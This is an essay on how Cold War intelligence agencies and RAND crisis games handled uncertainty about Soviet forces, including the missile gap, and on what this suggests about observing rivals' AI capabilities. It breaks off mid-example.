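# Observable military forces in Cold War games and invisible progress in AI development

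## What can be known about a rival's strength

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built large intelligence services to learn what the other could do to them. The weapons that worried them most were large objects such as missiles, bombers and submarines, which were served by bases. In September 1961, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers able to fire intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, State Department edition). An analyst who studies a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) today can count the data centres that house its computers, but cannot tell from the count what the AI systems inside can do.

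### Number, quality, readiness and intention

Intelligence officers usually begin by separating what a state could do from what it means to do. *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, which Abbot Smith wrote for fellow CIA officers, defines a foreign state's capabilities as the courses of action within its power that would affect American security. Smith gave the example of Britain, which could certainly have conquered Iceland. Nobody in Washington worried about this, because the conquest would have served no British aim in peacetime. Smith thought that setting out what a state can do and predicting what it will do both take knowledge, judgement, experience and luck. He thought prediction also takes "divination", whereas analysts can learn techniques for setting out what a state can do. The National Security Act of 1947, quoted in a CIA essay on the meaning of intelligence, also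 lists capabilities and intentions separately among the subjects of foreign intelligence.

Capability has three parts, which an observer can know to very different degrees: number, quality and readiness. Number covers how many weapons or machines exist and where they are. Quality, for a missile, means its range, accuracy and payload. Readiness depends on more than the weapon, since a finished missile is not ready for use without a trained crew, fuel and a warhead. The observer also needs to learn the leaders' intentions, meaning what they plan or are willing to do with these capabilities.

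In 1961, the US intelligence agencies knew some things about Soviet missile forces better than others. They had firmly identified about 50 fixed medium-range missile sites in the western Soviet Union, with roughly 200 launch pads. They could not establish whether each site would use missiles with a range of 700 or 1,100 nautical miles. They also could not tell whether individual sites were fully operational, although about three-quarters looked complete or nearly so. They saw a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet decided how large a long-range force they wanted by 1966. These findings appear in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) published by the State Department. An NIE is the agencies' agreed judgement on a question, with any dissents on record.

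Smith added that most statements about capability are "gross", meaning that they describe what a state could do if nobody resisted. Leaders need to know the "net" capability, which is what the state could achieve against the opposition it would probably meet. Calculating it requires knowledge of one's own forces and war plans, which intelligence agencies often lacked. Even a perfect count of enemy missiles would therefore not have been enough to predict how a war would go.

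### How Cold War agencies gathered the evidence

An observable is a sign that outsiders can detect and use to estimate a capability. Different kinds of reconnaissance detected different observables, and each was relevant mainly to one of the four questions.

Photographs from aircraft and satellites were best at showing the number and location of a rival's forces. Sidney Graybeal, a CIA missile analyst, recalled in an interview on a George Washington University website that American knowledge of Soviet ballistic missiles in the late 1950s and early 1960s came mainly from photographs of the test ranges taken by the high-flying U-2 aircraft. Analysts learned from these photographs what a launch site looked like, so they could search for the same layout elsewhere. The medium-range sites of 1961 followed three basic patterns, all of which closely resembled launch areas at the Kapustin Yar test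 range. Woods screened the sites from people on the ground but gave little protection against overhead cameras. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits aerial and satellite photography with giving the agency a more accurate view of Soviet missile capacity.

A photograph of a launch pad reveals little about how well the missile flies, so the United States intercepted radio signals from test flights. Once a missile leaves the pad, its designers can follow its components only through telemetry, which is the stream of measurements, such as pressure, temperature and acceleration, that the missile radios to the ground. Anyone with a suitable receiver in the right place can record the same signals. However, *Telemetry Analysis*, which David Brandwein wrote for CIA readers, explains that an eavesdropper's receiver usually picks up the signal only while the missile is above its horizon, and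 that the eavesdropper has no key showing which channel carries which measurement, or in what units.

Physics supplied part of the missing key. A rocket with constant thrust grows lighter as it burns propellant, so its acceleration rises along a predictable curve:

a × (K₁ − t) = K₂

Here a is the acceleration and t is the time since the stage ignited. K₁ is the starting weight divided by the rate at which the stage burns propellant, and K₂ is the thrust divided by that same rate. A trace that follows this curve is probably the record of acceleration. When t equals K₁, the rocket would have burned its entire weight and its acceleration would be infinite. No rocket reaches that point, but analysts could extend the curve to it.

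In Brandwein's example, the second stage ignites at 105 seconds and shuts down at 250, and the extended curve reaches infinity at 308. The stage burns for 145 seconds, and the weight left at shutdown would take another 58 seconds to burn at the same rate. That weight, the payload plus the empty stage, is 58/145, or 40 percent, of the propellant's weight. This gives an upper limit on the payload, but only as a ratio until analysts find an actual weight from some other clue. One such clue was the rhythm of the liquid sloshing in the fuel tanks, which depends on the tanks' diameter. Brandwein warned that mistakes carry forward just as successes do, because each step depends on the one before.

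Once a missile had entered service, its readiness and the workings of command systems became essential intelligence targets, according to *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Intercepted communications and radar signals were useful here. In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union began to install SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba. *NSA and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Johnson and Hatch) says that agents and photographs could reveal the missiles, but the first indication that they were in working order came on September 15, when the NSA reported that an associated radar had begun to operate, and American pilots over the island were at risk from then on.

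Signals intelligence also had gaps. Robert Hanyok, in the NSA's *A Reconsideration of the Role of SIGINT during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concluded that American signals intelligence tracked the status of Soviet forces worldwide well in autumn 1962 but never detected the ballistic missiles in Cuba. Bernard writes more generally that no single technical source could answer every question about a weapon, so analysts had to combine several.

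Alert levels, which describe how ready forces are to fight, also gave some indication of a rival's intentions. After President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, Moscow put its forces, especially its air defences, on very high alert but kept its offensive forces below the highest level. According to an NSA history quoted by the National Security Archive, this was a message to Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not launch first. That interpretation is plausible, but it is an inference about leaders' intentions from their forces' actions.

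More direct evidence of plans had to come from people. A CIA study of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, describes what clandestine sources added to American knowledge of its doctrine, strategy, capabilities and intentions between 1955 and 1985. The most famous agent of the period was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence. According to the CIA's *Lt. Col. Oleg Penkovsky*, his reports covered Soviet intentions as well as strength and technology. But the former CIA chief historian Benjamin Fischer told SPYSCAPE, for its article *Cuban Missile Crisis*, that Penkovsky was in no position to know the plans of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

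American estimates were, on the whole, weakest on Soviet intentions. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff found that virtually all of the American effort to collect and analyse intelligence went into capabilities, while analysts often simply assumed what Soviet intentions were and tended to treat them as fixed. Garthoff objects that Soviet plans partly responded to American ones, so Washington's reaction to a feared threat could alter the threat itself.

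### Political-military games

A political-military game explores a rival's possible choices by having teams play governments in a crisis. Lincoln Bloomfield, who helped run such games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described them in *Political Gaming* (1959) as, in their simplest form, an attempt to simulate how states interact. By convention, Blue is one's own side and Red is the adversary. A third team, Control, is made up of umpires. *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones 1985), which draws on about thirty years of games at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, lists the umpires' tasks. They present each new situation, play all the other countries and organisations that matter, and use judgement instead of a fixed formula to decide what the teams' moves lead to. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin 1964) describes a RAND game in which Blue represented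 the United States and Norway, Red the Soviet Union, and Control everybody else. In a later game of the same series, Blue and Red could negotiate by message, but Control screened the messages and could refuse to deliver them. Players therefore depend on Control for much of what they know about the other side.

### Where the capability of an AI system comes from

The AI systems discussed here are models, which are very large sets of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of software. Developers train a model rather than writing its abilities line by line. During training, a computer program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model gets better at predicting text or completing set tasks. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of calculation.

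The processing power used to develop AI is called compute. It comes from specialised chips, which developers install by the thousand in data centres that need a great deal of electricity. The same chips can train a new model, test research ideas or run finished models for customers, so someone who knows a developer's total compute still does not know how the developer divides it among these uses.

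A developer's strength also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability it gets from a given amount of compute. Efficiency rises with better model designs, data and training methods. Suppose that one developer has half as much compute as its rival but has found methods that need only a third as much for the same result. It effectively has one and a half times the rival's resources (½ × 3), but an analyst who counted chips would rank it behind the rival. This arithmetic is a simplification, since an improvement may help with some abilities more than others. Still, such improvements are hard for outsiders to see, because a new training method may amount to a few pages of code and needs no new building.

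Outsiders can learn something about the quality of a publicly sold model by using it, but they cannot do this with an unreleased model, which the developer may be using internally. Missile designers had to broadcast their test measurements because the missile flew away from them, whereas an AI developer can test a model on its own computers and keep the results there.

The four Cold War questions about number, quality, readiness and intention still apply, though some apply differently to AI. Counting data centres and chips makes sense, but counting models is much less useful because the owner of one trained model can run as many copies as its compute allows. Quality is what the model can do, such as finding a way into a rival's military networks. Readiness depends on whether anyone has tested the model for such a task, connected it to the necessary tools and reserved the compute to run it.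 Intention may involve companies as well as governments, since private companies lead much of the development and their plans may differ from their government's.

### Three reasons for not knowing

Some facts are hard to observe even when nobody hides them. American listening stations rarely received telemetry from a Soviet missile before lift-off, because the launch pad was below their horizon. A receiver in a better place would have helped. Algorithmic efficiency is similarly hard to observe, but there is no obvious place to observe it from.

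Rivals deliberately hide other facts. Arms shipments reached Cuba in 1961 with suspiciously blank cargo manifests, and Johnson and Hatch describe how the Cubans unloaded ships at night and kept onlookers away from the wharf. An observer who suspects concealment cannot take a lack of signs as reassurance. But concealment may attract attention, as those manifests did, and rivals can agree to limit it. Bernard recounts how the two superpowers did so for missile tests. Their 1979 arms agreement, SALT II, banned encrypting telemetry where this would impede checks on compliance, and a 1991 treaty, START, called for them to exchange recordings from certain flights.

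Some facts are not yet known even to the owner. Bernard observes that early in a missile programme the results are unknown "to all parties", including the designers. AI developers are often in this position even after they have trained a model, because they discover many of its abilities through testing and can easily miss one they have no test for. A commentary from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, extends the point to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. In 1949 American and British aircraft caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test on paper filters. The commentary predicts no such marker for superintelligence and suggests that people may recognise it only gradually, after it has arrived. Better sensors, spies and disclosure agreements are of limited use here, because a spy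 who copied all of the developer's test results would be no more certain than the developer, and a government that described its AI honestly to a rival could still be wrong.

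## How Cold War crisis games told players what the enemy had

The organisers of a Cold War crisis game gave players a scenario, maps and figures on both sides' forces, so players did not usually have to work out the enemy's strength from photographs and intercepted signals. Jones, who designed games at RAND for decades, calls the document containing the figures a "fact book". Each team received one before its first move, and it covered the organisations and equipment that the team and its opponents could use.

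### RAND's three European crises

Three games played at RAND show this practice in detail. Averch and Lavin described them in a memorandum for the US Air Force in August 1964. The games were set between 1966 and 1969, a few years in the future, and dealt with crises in northern, central and southern Europe. Players could escalate to a limited war with conventional or tactical nuclear weapons, or to a general war. Three or four people spent two to four weeks preparing and running each game. They wrote a detailed history of the events before the crisis, compiled reference data on military resources and drew maps.

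The North Flank Exercise involved 17 people and took about a month, but the teams played on only two afternoons. They had documents and display maps showing NATO and Soviet military resources, and two retired officers attended as consultants. Blue, Red and Control had five members each. Blue and Red spent about an hour planning in separate rooms, then met in one room and revealed their plans to each other. Control ruled on what would have happened, and the teams went away to plan again. Averch and Lavin thought that seeing the other side's plans unrealistically affected the next round of secret planning. The game also had no adequate place for diplomacy and drifted towards judging how well the forces would perform.

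The organisers stopped these joint sessions for the Central Front Exercise. The teams met on five successive mornings and sent their plans to Control in writing. A member of Control sat with each team to record its arguments and speak for the team's allies.

The South Flank Exercise lasted two weeks, and Blue and Red met on alternate mornings to leave time for research. The organisers divided Blue into two sections, one with a President and a Secretary of State and the other with a Secretary of Defense and a Chief of Staff. The sections could communicate only through formal meetings or notes that Control screened. The President's section could not get military information quickly enough, while the military section felt that too many people stood between it and Red. Both problems came from how the organisers had divided Blue, and would have arisen even if Red had concealed nothing.

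In all three games, the organisers fixed the nuclear balance in advance. Averch and Lavin wrote that it was "by hypothesis, one of stable mutual deterrence", meaning that either side could suffer a nuclear first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. The organisers also chose places where the United States would be at a clear local disadvantage. Players accepted both conditions as part of the game.

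### What the teams could not find out

The players knew much less about what the other side wanted. Control, which also played the third countries, had complete information from both teams, but Averch and Lavin found that it tended to block sources of information that real leaders would have had. Real governments talk through ambassadors and informal agents they can later disown, and they learn continuously about each other's attitudes as well as capabilities. In the games, Blue and Red could communicate only by formal notes and "hot-line" messages, all of which went through Control. Some of their misunderstandings lasted so long that Averch and Lavin considered them artificial.

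In the South Flank Exercise, for example, Blue sent a diplomatic note to an important third country and received no reply. Red learned that the same country was wavering in its loyalties. Blue drew conclusions from the silence and took actions it might otherwise have avoided, while Red told Control that it was willing to accept Blue's terms. Control wanted the game to continue, so it changed the country's behaviour. Both teams' conclusions turned out to be wrong only because Control intervened after they had drawn them.

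The teams also had little chance to explore what the other side's messages meant. A diplomatic note without a military move tended to look weak, as did an attempt to calm the crisis. A firm note with a strong military move suggested a willingness to escalate. Players had few ways to appear resolute without seeming aggressive.

Offering the opponent a dignified way out was also hard, because a team first had to know what mattered to the opponent's prestige. Averch and Lavin wrote that the game structure "starved" both teams of this information and that this contributed to escalation. But they also blamed the European setting, where both superpowers had a great deal at stake, and the teams' rules of thumb. Blue would begin with small steps, which Red would match. Blue would then decide that small steps were useless and sharply increase the violence without testing Red's intentions again.

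Averch and Lavin thought a real crisis might escalate much more slowly, though they were unsure whether it would stop at a lower level. The games do not show how much of the escalation came from poor information, because the organisers never replayed the same crisis with better communications.

### Known forces and unknown aims

The organisers of these games largely settled what each side could do before play began, so most of the remaining uncertainty was about what each side intended. The teams started with data on both sides' forces. The games also assumed stable deterrence, which removed the most dangerous doubt about those forces, whether one side could destroy the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Blue could not discover halfway through the crisis that its missiles were too vulnerable to survive, or that Red had too few to retaliate. But Blue still did not know what Red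 planned, how much Red cared about the disputed territory or how far Red would go to keep it. Averch and Lavin saw the teams misjudge each other on these matters.

The effect is clearest in Blue's arguments about how to escalate. Some players favoured "continuous" escalation, where each step goes only slightly beyond what the country is already doing. Small steps let a country test its adversary's intentions at a low level of violence and leave the adversary room to back down. Other players objected that Red could predict small steps and match them, since it was stronger locally. They preferred "quantum" jumps, which would leave Red unable to calculate the risk of going further.

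The fixed balance made those jumps difficult to use as a threat. Both teams knew that a nuclear attack would bring an unacceptable reply, so Blue had to persuade Red that it might act irrationally and use means out of all proportion to its interests. Blue tried acting somewhat irrationally, but Red tended to dismiss such moves as bluff. The whole dispute was about whether Red would believe that Blue was willing to carry out its threats. The assumption of stable deterrence meant that Blue could not argue for a disarming strike because Red might have few working missiles, or for firing early because its own missiles might not survive an attack.

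Players could still be unsure about "net" capability, even when they knew exactly how many divisions the enemy had. Control used its judgement to decide how battles would go, and the players' choices depended heavily on how quickly each side could bring more forces to the area. Political leaders in the games sometimes wanted a military capability that did not exist and told the military to improvise one.

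Control could have hidden forces from the teams. Jones explains that in the usual form of these games, Control also plays "intelligence". After each round, it gives each team a different description of the situation, limited to what that team's government would probably know. An organiser could therefore have left a missile base out of Blue's description and let Blue find it later. But Jones notes that Control cannot supply all the signals, irrelevant messages and "noise" that reach a real government. Even a team with incomplete reports would have had a much easier task than real analysts, who had to find the evidence themselves.

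### Earlier games at RAND

RAND had already tried two very different ways of handling information in the 1950s, when its mathematicians and its social scientists each built a game called the "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) uses RAND's archives to compare the two games.

In the mathematicians' 1954 game, each player could see as much of the other players' boards as the layout of the room allowed. The players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities, and they could make alliances, organise sabotage or go to war. Under the rules, a country hit by a hydrogen bomb lost 30 to 60 percent of its capital, 15 to 40 percent of its population and 15 to 30 percent of its military strength, depending on the circumstances. Players therefore knew what the enemy had and what damage it would do to them. RAND's systems research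 laboratory, which helped to run the game, complained that this openness destroyed any realism and prevented the referees from controlling the flow of information.

The social scientists played their game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Players submitted their moves to referees in writing and proposed who should learn of them. The referees could overrule these proposals, and they could leak part of a move, or a false version of it, to the other side. But players had much less freedom over weapons. The game began from the real state of the world, which players were supposed to know, and referees could reject a move that relied on weapons the country did not actually have, such as a secret missile invented by a Soviet player.

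A team called the Committee on Nature was a partial exception. It introduced events outside any government's control, such as famines, deaths of important people and certain technological developments, so a country's capability could change during play. Bloomfield recalled that the 1956 game anticipated the speed of Soviet technological advances shortly before it became news. In one round, the players worried about Soviet missile capabilities and how to defend Europe. The European teams refused to commit large sums to defence until someone convinced them that the proposed weapons and tactics would make sense. Their uncertainty about what the weapons would achieve in a war divided the alliance while the Soviet team pursued a "peaceful" foreign policy. Raymond Garthoff, who played on the Soviet team in the fourth round, later criticised American intelligence for neglecting Soviet intentions,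 which the political games emphasised.

The two Cold War Games also ended differently. The mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons repeatedly. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, after which a player representing an invented Middle Eastern power occupied both countries. The social scientists' game never went nuclear. Emery argues that its realism made the players feel responsible for the consequences of their moves. This is plausible, but the games differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of realism or of hidden moves. The comparison does show that clear knowledge of the enemy's forces was not enough to make players cautious.

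### Games at MIT and the Pentagon

The social scientists' method spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Bloomfield ran games from 1958. He thought that material factors generally decided war games, whereas political games emphasised people. His first large exercise, a three-day game with ten teams at Endicott House in autumn 1958, began with a coup against the Polish government. Bloomfield advised organisers to keep the crisis, and any maps or papers that would reveal it, secret until play began. The final information before a game often came as imaginary press releases, including leaked reports of military movements. Players therefore learned of the crisis suddenly, as real officials might, but the surprise was in the event and in other governments' reactions to it. Bloomfield also warned that distributing documents too efficiently would fail to reproduce the delays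 that trouble real leaders.

MIT's players filled gaps in the scenario from their own knowledge. Barringer and Whaley (1965) surveyed all 148 senior participants in nine games for *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, and 82 responded. About a fifth complained that it was hard to grasp a scenario set several years ahead, with several important new assumptions in an otherwise unchanged world. Barringer and Whaley concluded that no scenario can list every assumption, and that players tend to fall back on what they believe about the present. They therefore advised organisers to stay close to present reality. This would have made the games easier to play, but a mistaken belief about Soviet forces could then enter a game without anyone writing it into the scenario.

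The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency used similar documents. Its game SIGMA I-64, held from April 6 to 9, 1964, tested American strategies for an escalating war in Vietnam. Three teams of about 15 people from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies each played two moves. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Game Outline* includes initial scenarios, background information and a "Fact Book". Jones uses the same name for the document describing both sides' capabilities, so the Pentagon's version probably had the same function.

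In the SIGMA games, Blue relied on bombing to destroy important targets, weaken Viet Cong morale and eventually make the North Vietnamese government collapse, but the bombing failed. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, quotes the game director's judgement in 1964 that North Vietnam could probably absorb "any quantity of punishment" South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids. Blue's main difficulty was not a hidden army, and it could not have worked out from the number of North Vietnamese soldiers how much bombing their government would endure. Endurance depends partly on resources and partly on will, so it is not purely a matter of capability or of intention.

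### The SAFE game and limited intelligence

The clearest Cold War exception was RAND's Strategy and Force Evaluation game, or SAFE, in which two sides planned their forces over ten years instead of managing a crisis. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) reports that RAND played it six times in 1962. Players worked out the rational consequences of given policies, budgets and "(limited) intelligence information" rather than acting as particular leaders. The limited intelligence implies that neither side could see everything the other was buying. A planner in this position may spend money on a defence against weapons that the rival never builds, or leave a gap that the rival later exploits.

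Although SAFE limited what players knew of the other side, it treated much of a weapon's value as calculable. *Beyond the Black Box* (Mobley, 1987), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis on war gaming, presents SAFE as typical of a period when analysts preferred things they could measure. SAFE's designers believed they could calculate the forces a country needed "with reasonable precision", using each weapon's combat effectiveness per dollar. Mobley considered the Joint War Games Agency's political games unusual for the period because most analysis left out political and psychological factors.

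Brown and Paxson later compared the forces in the six games with those that the superpowers actually built. The main reasons for the differences included unforeseen changes in policy and technology. The game had also offered players too few choices and let them introduce and retire weapons unrealistically quickly. RAND had intended SAFE for orientation, not prediction, so these errors do not make it a failure, but they show that assuming a fixed list of weapons is riskier when a game covers ten years than when it covers two weeks.

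### Was the fixed balance a reasonable simplification?

Keeping the nuclear balance fixed was reasonable for the questions that Averch and Lavin asked. They wanted to find out what limits leaders face in a crisis, whether the same patterns appear in different crises and what forces leaders might need. A fixed balance made the three crises easier to compare. A short crisis also leaves little time to build missiles, although it may leave enough time to move troops, which the games allowed. An unfamiliar weapon would have given players another assumption to absorb when they were already short of time. Averch and Lavin thought that games could suggest theories for other research to test, and they did not treat the results as predictions.

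But the fixed balance left out a real danger, because governments can be wrong even about forces that are not changing. One small staff prepared the data for each of the 1964 games, and Red's players were Americans with no independent knowledge of Soviet forces. Real Soviet leaders knew things about their missiles that Washington did not, and American fears of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor had shown how large the resulting error could be. Two teams that start with the same figures will not reproduce a crisis in which two governments believe different things about the same missiles. Red cannot successfully exaggerate its strength if Blue already has the correct number, and Blue has no reason to attack out of fear of a force it knows to be small.

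Averch and Lavin's remarks on Cuba show the same emphasis on will. They wrote that before sending missiles there, Moscow had certainly made some calculation of what the United States could do, but had misjudged what it would do. Washington then had to change the Soviet estimate of its intentions. This explains an important part of the crisis, but Washington also had to discover the missiles before it could respond to them. The 1964 games did not test how players would react to such a discovery.

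The omission matters most for what we can learn from the games about escalation. The teams escalated while assuming that neither side could win by striking first. Doubt about this might have made them more careful, since each step would have carried an unknown risk, or it might have made them strike sooner, for fear of losing their weapons. The games provide no evidence about which is more likely.

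How serious this is depends on what the organisers wanted from a game. Goldhamer and Speier helped create the social scientists' game at RAND. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), they valued such exercises for education, for suggesting new research and for testing a strategy before it is tried in reality. A student can learn a good deal about diplomacy from a game with the wrong number of missiles, but a government that tests a strategy in the same game may come away with unwarranted confidence. The designers of RAND's recent exercises on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) also have to decide how much each team should know about the other's capability.

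RAND later developed a way to relax the assumption. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes an automated war game in which computer models could replace the Red and Blue teams. The system allowed for incomplete information about the other side's forces and delays in receiving intelligence. Red and Blue could also use different models to calculate the result of the same battle, so their estimates of what a known force could do could differ. Davis and Winnefeld considered such mistakes and differences crucial to understanding escalation. The system also let analysts run many scenarios and change the assumptions between them, which would have taken human teams far longer. However, the computer players had access to the range of war plans available to each other, though not to which decisions the other would make. Human players in the 1964 games had started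 with data on the enemy's forces and had to guess its plans.

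## How the missile gap arose and how it closed

The players in RAND's crisis games received tables of Soviet forces, but a few years earlier the American government had been badly wrong about the number of Soviet ICBMs, the most important figure in such a table. Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs earlier and in larger numbers than the United States, a disparity known as the "missile gap". In fact, the United States was ahead by 1961 at the latest and probably by 1959, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and documents on the affair.

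### The estimates in order

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who had worked on the estimates, called this the greatest overestimate of the period in a November 1968 review, which is included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, attributes the figure of 500 to a November 1957 estimate with later dates, the end of 1962 or, if the Soviets ran a crash programme, the end of 1961.

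The agencies gradually moved these dates back. In February 1960 they forecast the number of operational launchers for the first time, and expected 140 to 200 by mid-1961. A launcher is the pad or silo from which a missile is fired, so counting launchers gave a better idea than counting missiles of how many the Soviet Union could fire at once. In August 1960 the agencies still disagreed after re-examining all the available evidence on production and deployment, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. For mid-1963, the CIA expected 400 ICBMs, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200.

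By June 1961 the main estimate for that summer had fallen to between 50 and 100 launchers, according to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). On September 21 the agencies cut it to between 10 and 25.

Even this was too high. Drawing on later analysis of the whole Soviet programme in the 1960s, the CIA historians Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, whose essay Bird and Bird also reprint, count four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. In their October 1963 estimate (Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, 1963), the agencies also found that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM at only four launchers, all in one complex, but they counted launchers at the Tyuratam test range separately. The Soviets could have fired missiles from the range in a war, so the best current count for mid-1961 is four launchers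 in the field and perhaps a few more at Tyuratam.

The table shows how many launchers the agencies expected or believed the Soviet Union to have in mid-1961. The main figure in the last row is for September.

| Date of estimate | Main or CIA estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | Between the services' figures | About 200 | About 50 |
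| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | Accepted the main estimate |

### What the tests revealed

The agencies knew much more about the missile itself. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, explained the difference in a briefing note of February 14, 1961, which Stoertz later found and attached to his review. Kent was confident that the United States had detected nearly all successful Soviet ICBM and space launches. From these launches and photographs of the test range, analysts could work out the missile's range, general shape, propulsion and guidance. They could also estimate its accuracy, reliability and explosive power within margins he considered tolerable.

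Kent wrote that production and deployment were "very different ground" because the evidence was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to make no numerical estimate. The agencies knew a good deal about the quality of the Soviet missile but very little about how many the Soviets had.

Geography explains much of this difference. Soviet ICBM tests began at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan and usually ended on the Kamchatka Peninsula, so the Americans knew where to point their instruments. But the Soviets could deploy a finished missile almost anywhere with a railway. The agencies' June 1961 map of areas suitable for deployment included much of the country between Moscow and Lake Baikal.

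Analysts could not find the factory either. They narrowed the search to a few large plants, probably in the city of Kuybyshev, and calculated that one such plant, at a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month, could have produced 125 to 200 for operational use by mid-1961. The CIA document presents this as an example and states that the real number could be higher or lower. The calculation showed only what Soviet industry could have built, and Soviet leaders had chosen to build far less.

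### Why the estimates were so high

The June 1961 estimate describes Soviet secrecy that went well beyond hiding launch sites. Officials withheld the names of the test ranges even after Western newspapers had printed them, moved missile equipment at night and harassed or rerouted foreign observers. They also gave missile personnel special addresses for private telegrams, apparently so that the messages would not reveal where they were stationed. The estimate recognised that such secrecy could hide a large force, but the same secrecy could equally hide a small one.

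Khrushchev encouraged the Americans to assume that the Soviet missile force was large. On February 5, 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact, according to Parkinson and Potter. The bluff was convincing because the missile did work. About 80 percent of those launched between mid-1957 and mid-1960 performed reliably in flight. American analysts could confirm Khrushchev's claims about the missile's quality but had no good way to check his claims about numbers.

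Analysts also reasoned from what they thought Soviet leaders wanted. This had already misled them about bombers. At an air display in 1955, the Soviets appear to have flown the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the stand in different formations. Observers thought there were at least 20, and analysts inferred a total of up to 40, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Kaplan cautions that nobody ever confirmed the trick.

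In Kaplan's account, Air Force analysts then estimated future production from the Moscow factory's floor space, assuming a second shift of workers and a second factory. They forecast about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had found that the Soviets would need roughly that many to attack the United States, which made the figure seem plausible. But CIA economists noticed that the tail numbers on photographed aircraft ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not ten, and that the forecast should be about half as large. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

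The dispute ended when Sputnik turned everyone's attention to missiles. Kaplan claims that Air Force analysts simply replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. Stoertz's review is less blunt, but it also lists the cut in Soviet bomber programmes among the reasons analysts expected many missiles. They thought the Soviets had probably given up bombers to concentrate on missiles. If the review is right, evidence that should have cast doubt on Soviet ambitions instead raised the missile forecast.

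Photographs could have exposed the error earlier, but there were too few. The U-2 made 24 flights over the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. Francis Gary Powers's planned route on May 1, 1960, included suspected launch complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, but the Soviets shot him down before he reached them. Photographs of those sites might have shown that the Soviets were preparing for a new missile instead of covering the country with the old one.

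Military planners and Congress wanted a number anyway. According to his note, Kent considered the ICBM the only Soviet threat that the United States could not answer, so the agencies felt they had to provide one. The number also affected which targets the Soviets could threaten. In June 1961 the agencies calculated what the Soviets could theoretically do in one salvo, assuming almost perfect surprise. About 50 launchers would give them high assurance of exploding a warhead over each of the 25 main American metropolitan areas. With about 100, they would have a moderate chance of severely damaging the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force. With about 200, they could also threaten lightly protected missile sites. A force of 200 might therefore have disarmed much of the American deterrent, which would have been impossible with only four.

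In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said that the estimates had fallen because analysts were now considering what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. This alarmed senators. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told them that new evidence had also contributed to the change. In particular, a panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet ICBM tests by mid-1959, and there had been only 25 by August. The panel took this as a sign that the Soviets were not rushing. Roger Hilsman, the head of intelligence at the State Department, still argued in June 1961 that the agencies should report the largest force the Soviets could have, which he put at 200, as well as the most probable one. Reporting both would have shown policymakers how uncertain the estimate was, but they could easily have planned against the larger number and forgotten how unlikely it was.

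The armed services' interests also influenced the argument. A large Soviet missile force was the Air Force's best argument for more bombers and missiles, while the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. The August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter conclude supported the services' short-term interests. But those interests do not fully explain the error, because the CIA was not seeking money for bombers and its estimate was also far too high. Even the Army and Navy expected about 50 launchers in mid-1961, more than ten times the true number.

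### What an empty search was worth

By April 1960 an interagency group had evaluated about 95 suspected launch locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and classed no others as probable. According to Stoertz's review, the estimators concluded from such results that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. This was correct, because the searchers had not seen most of the country. But an empty search is still some evidence against a large force, and it is stronger evidence if the search was likely to find such a force.

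The following example is illustrative and uses invented numbers. Suppose that searchers have the same chance, d, of detecting each launch site, and that finding or missing one site does not affect their chance of finding another. If there are k sites, the chance that they see none is:

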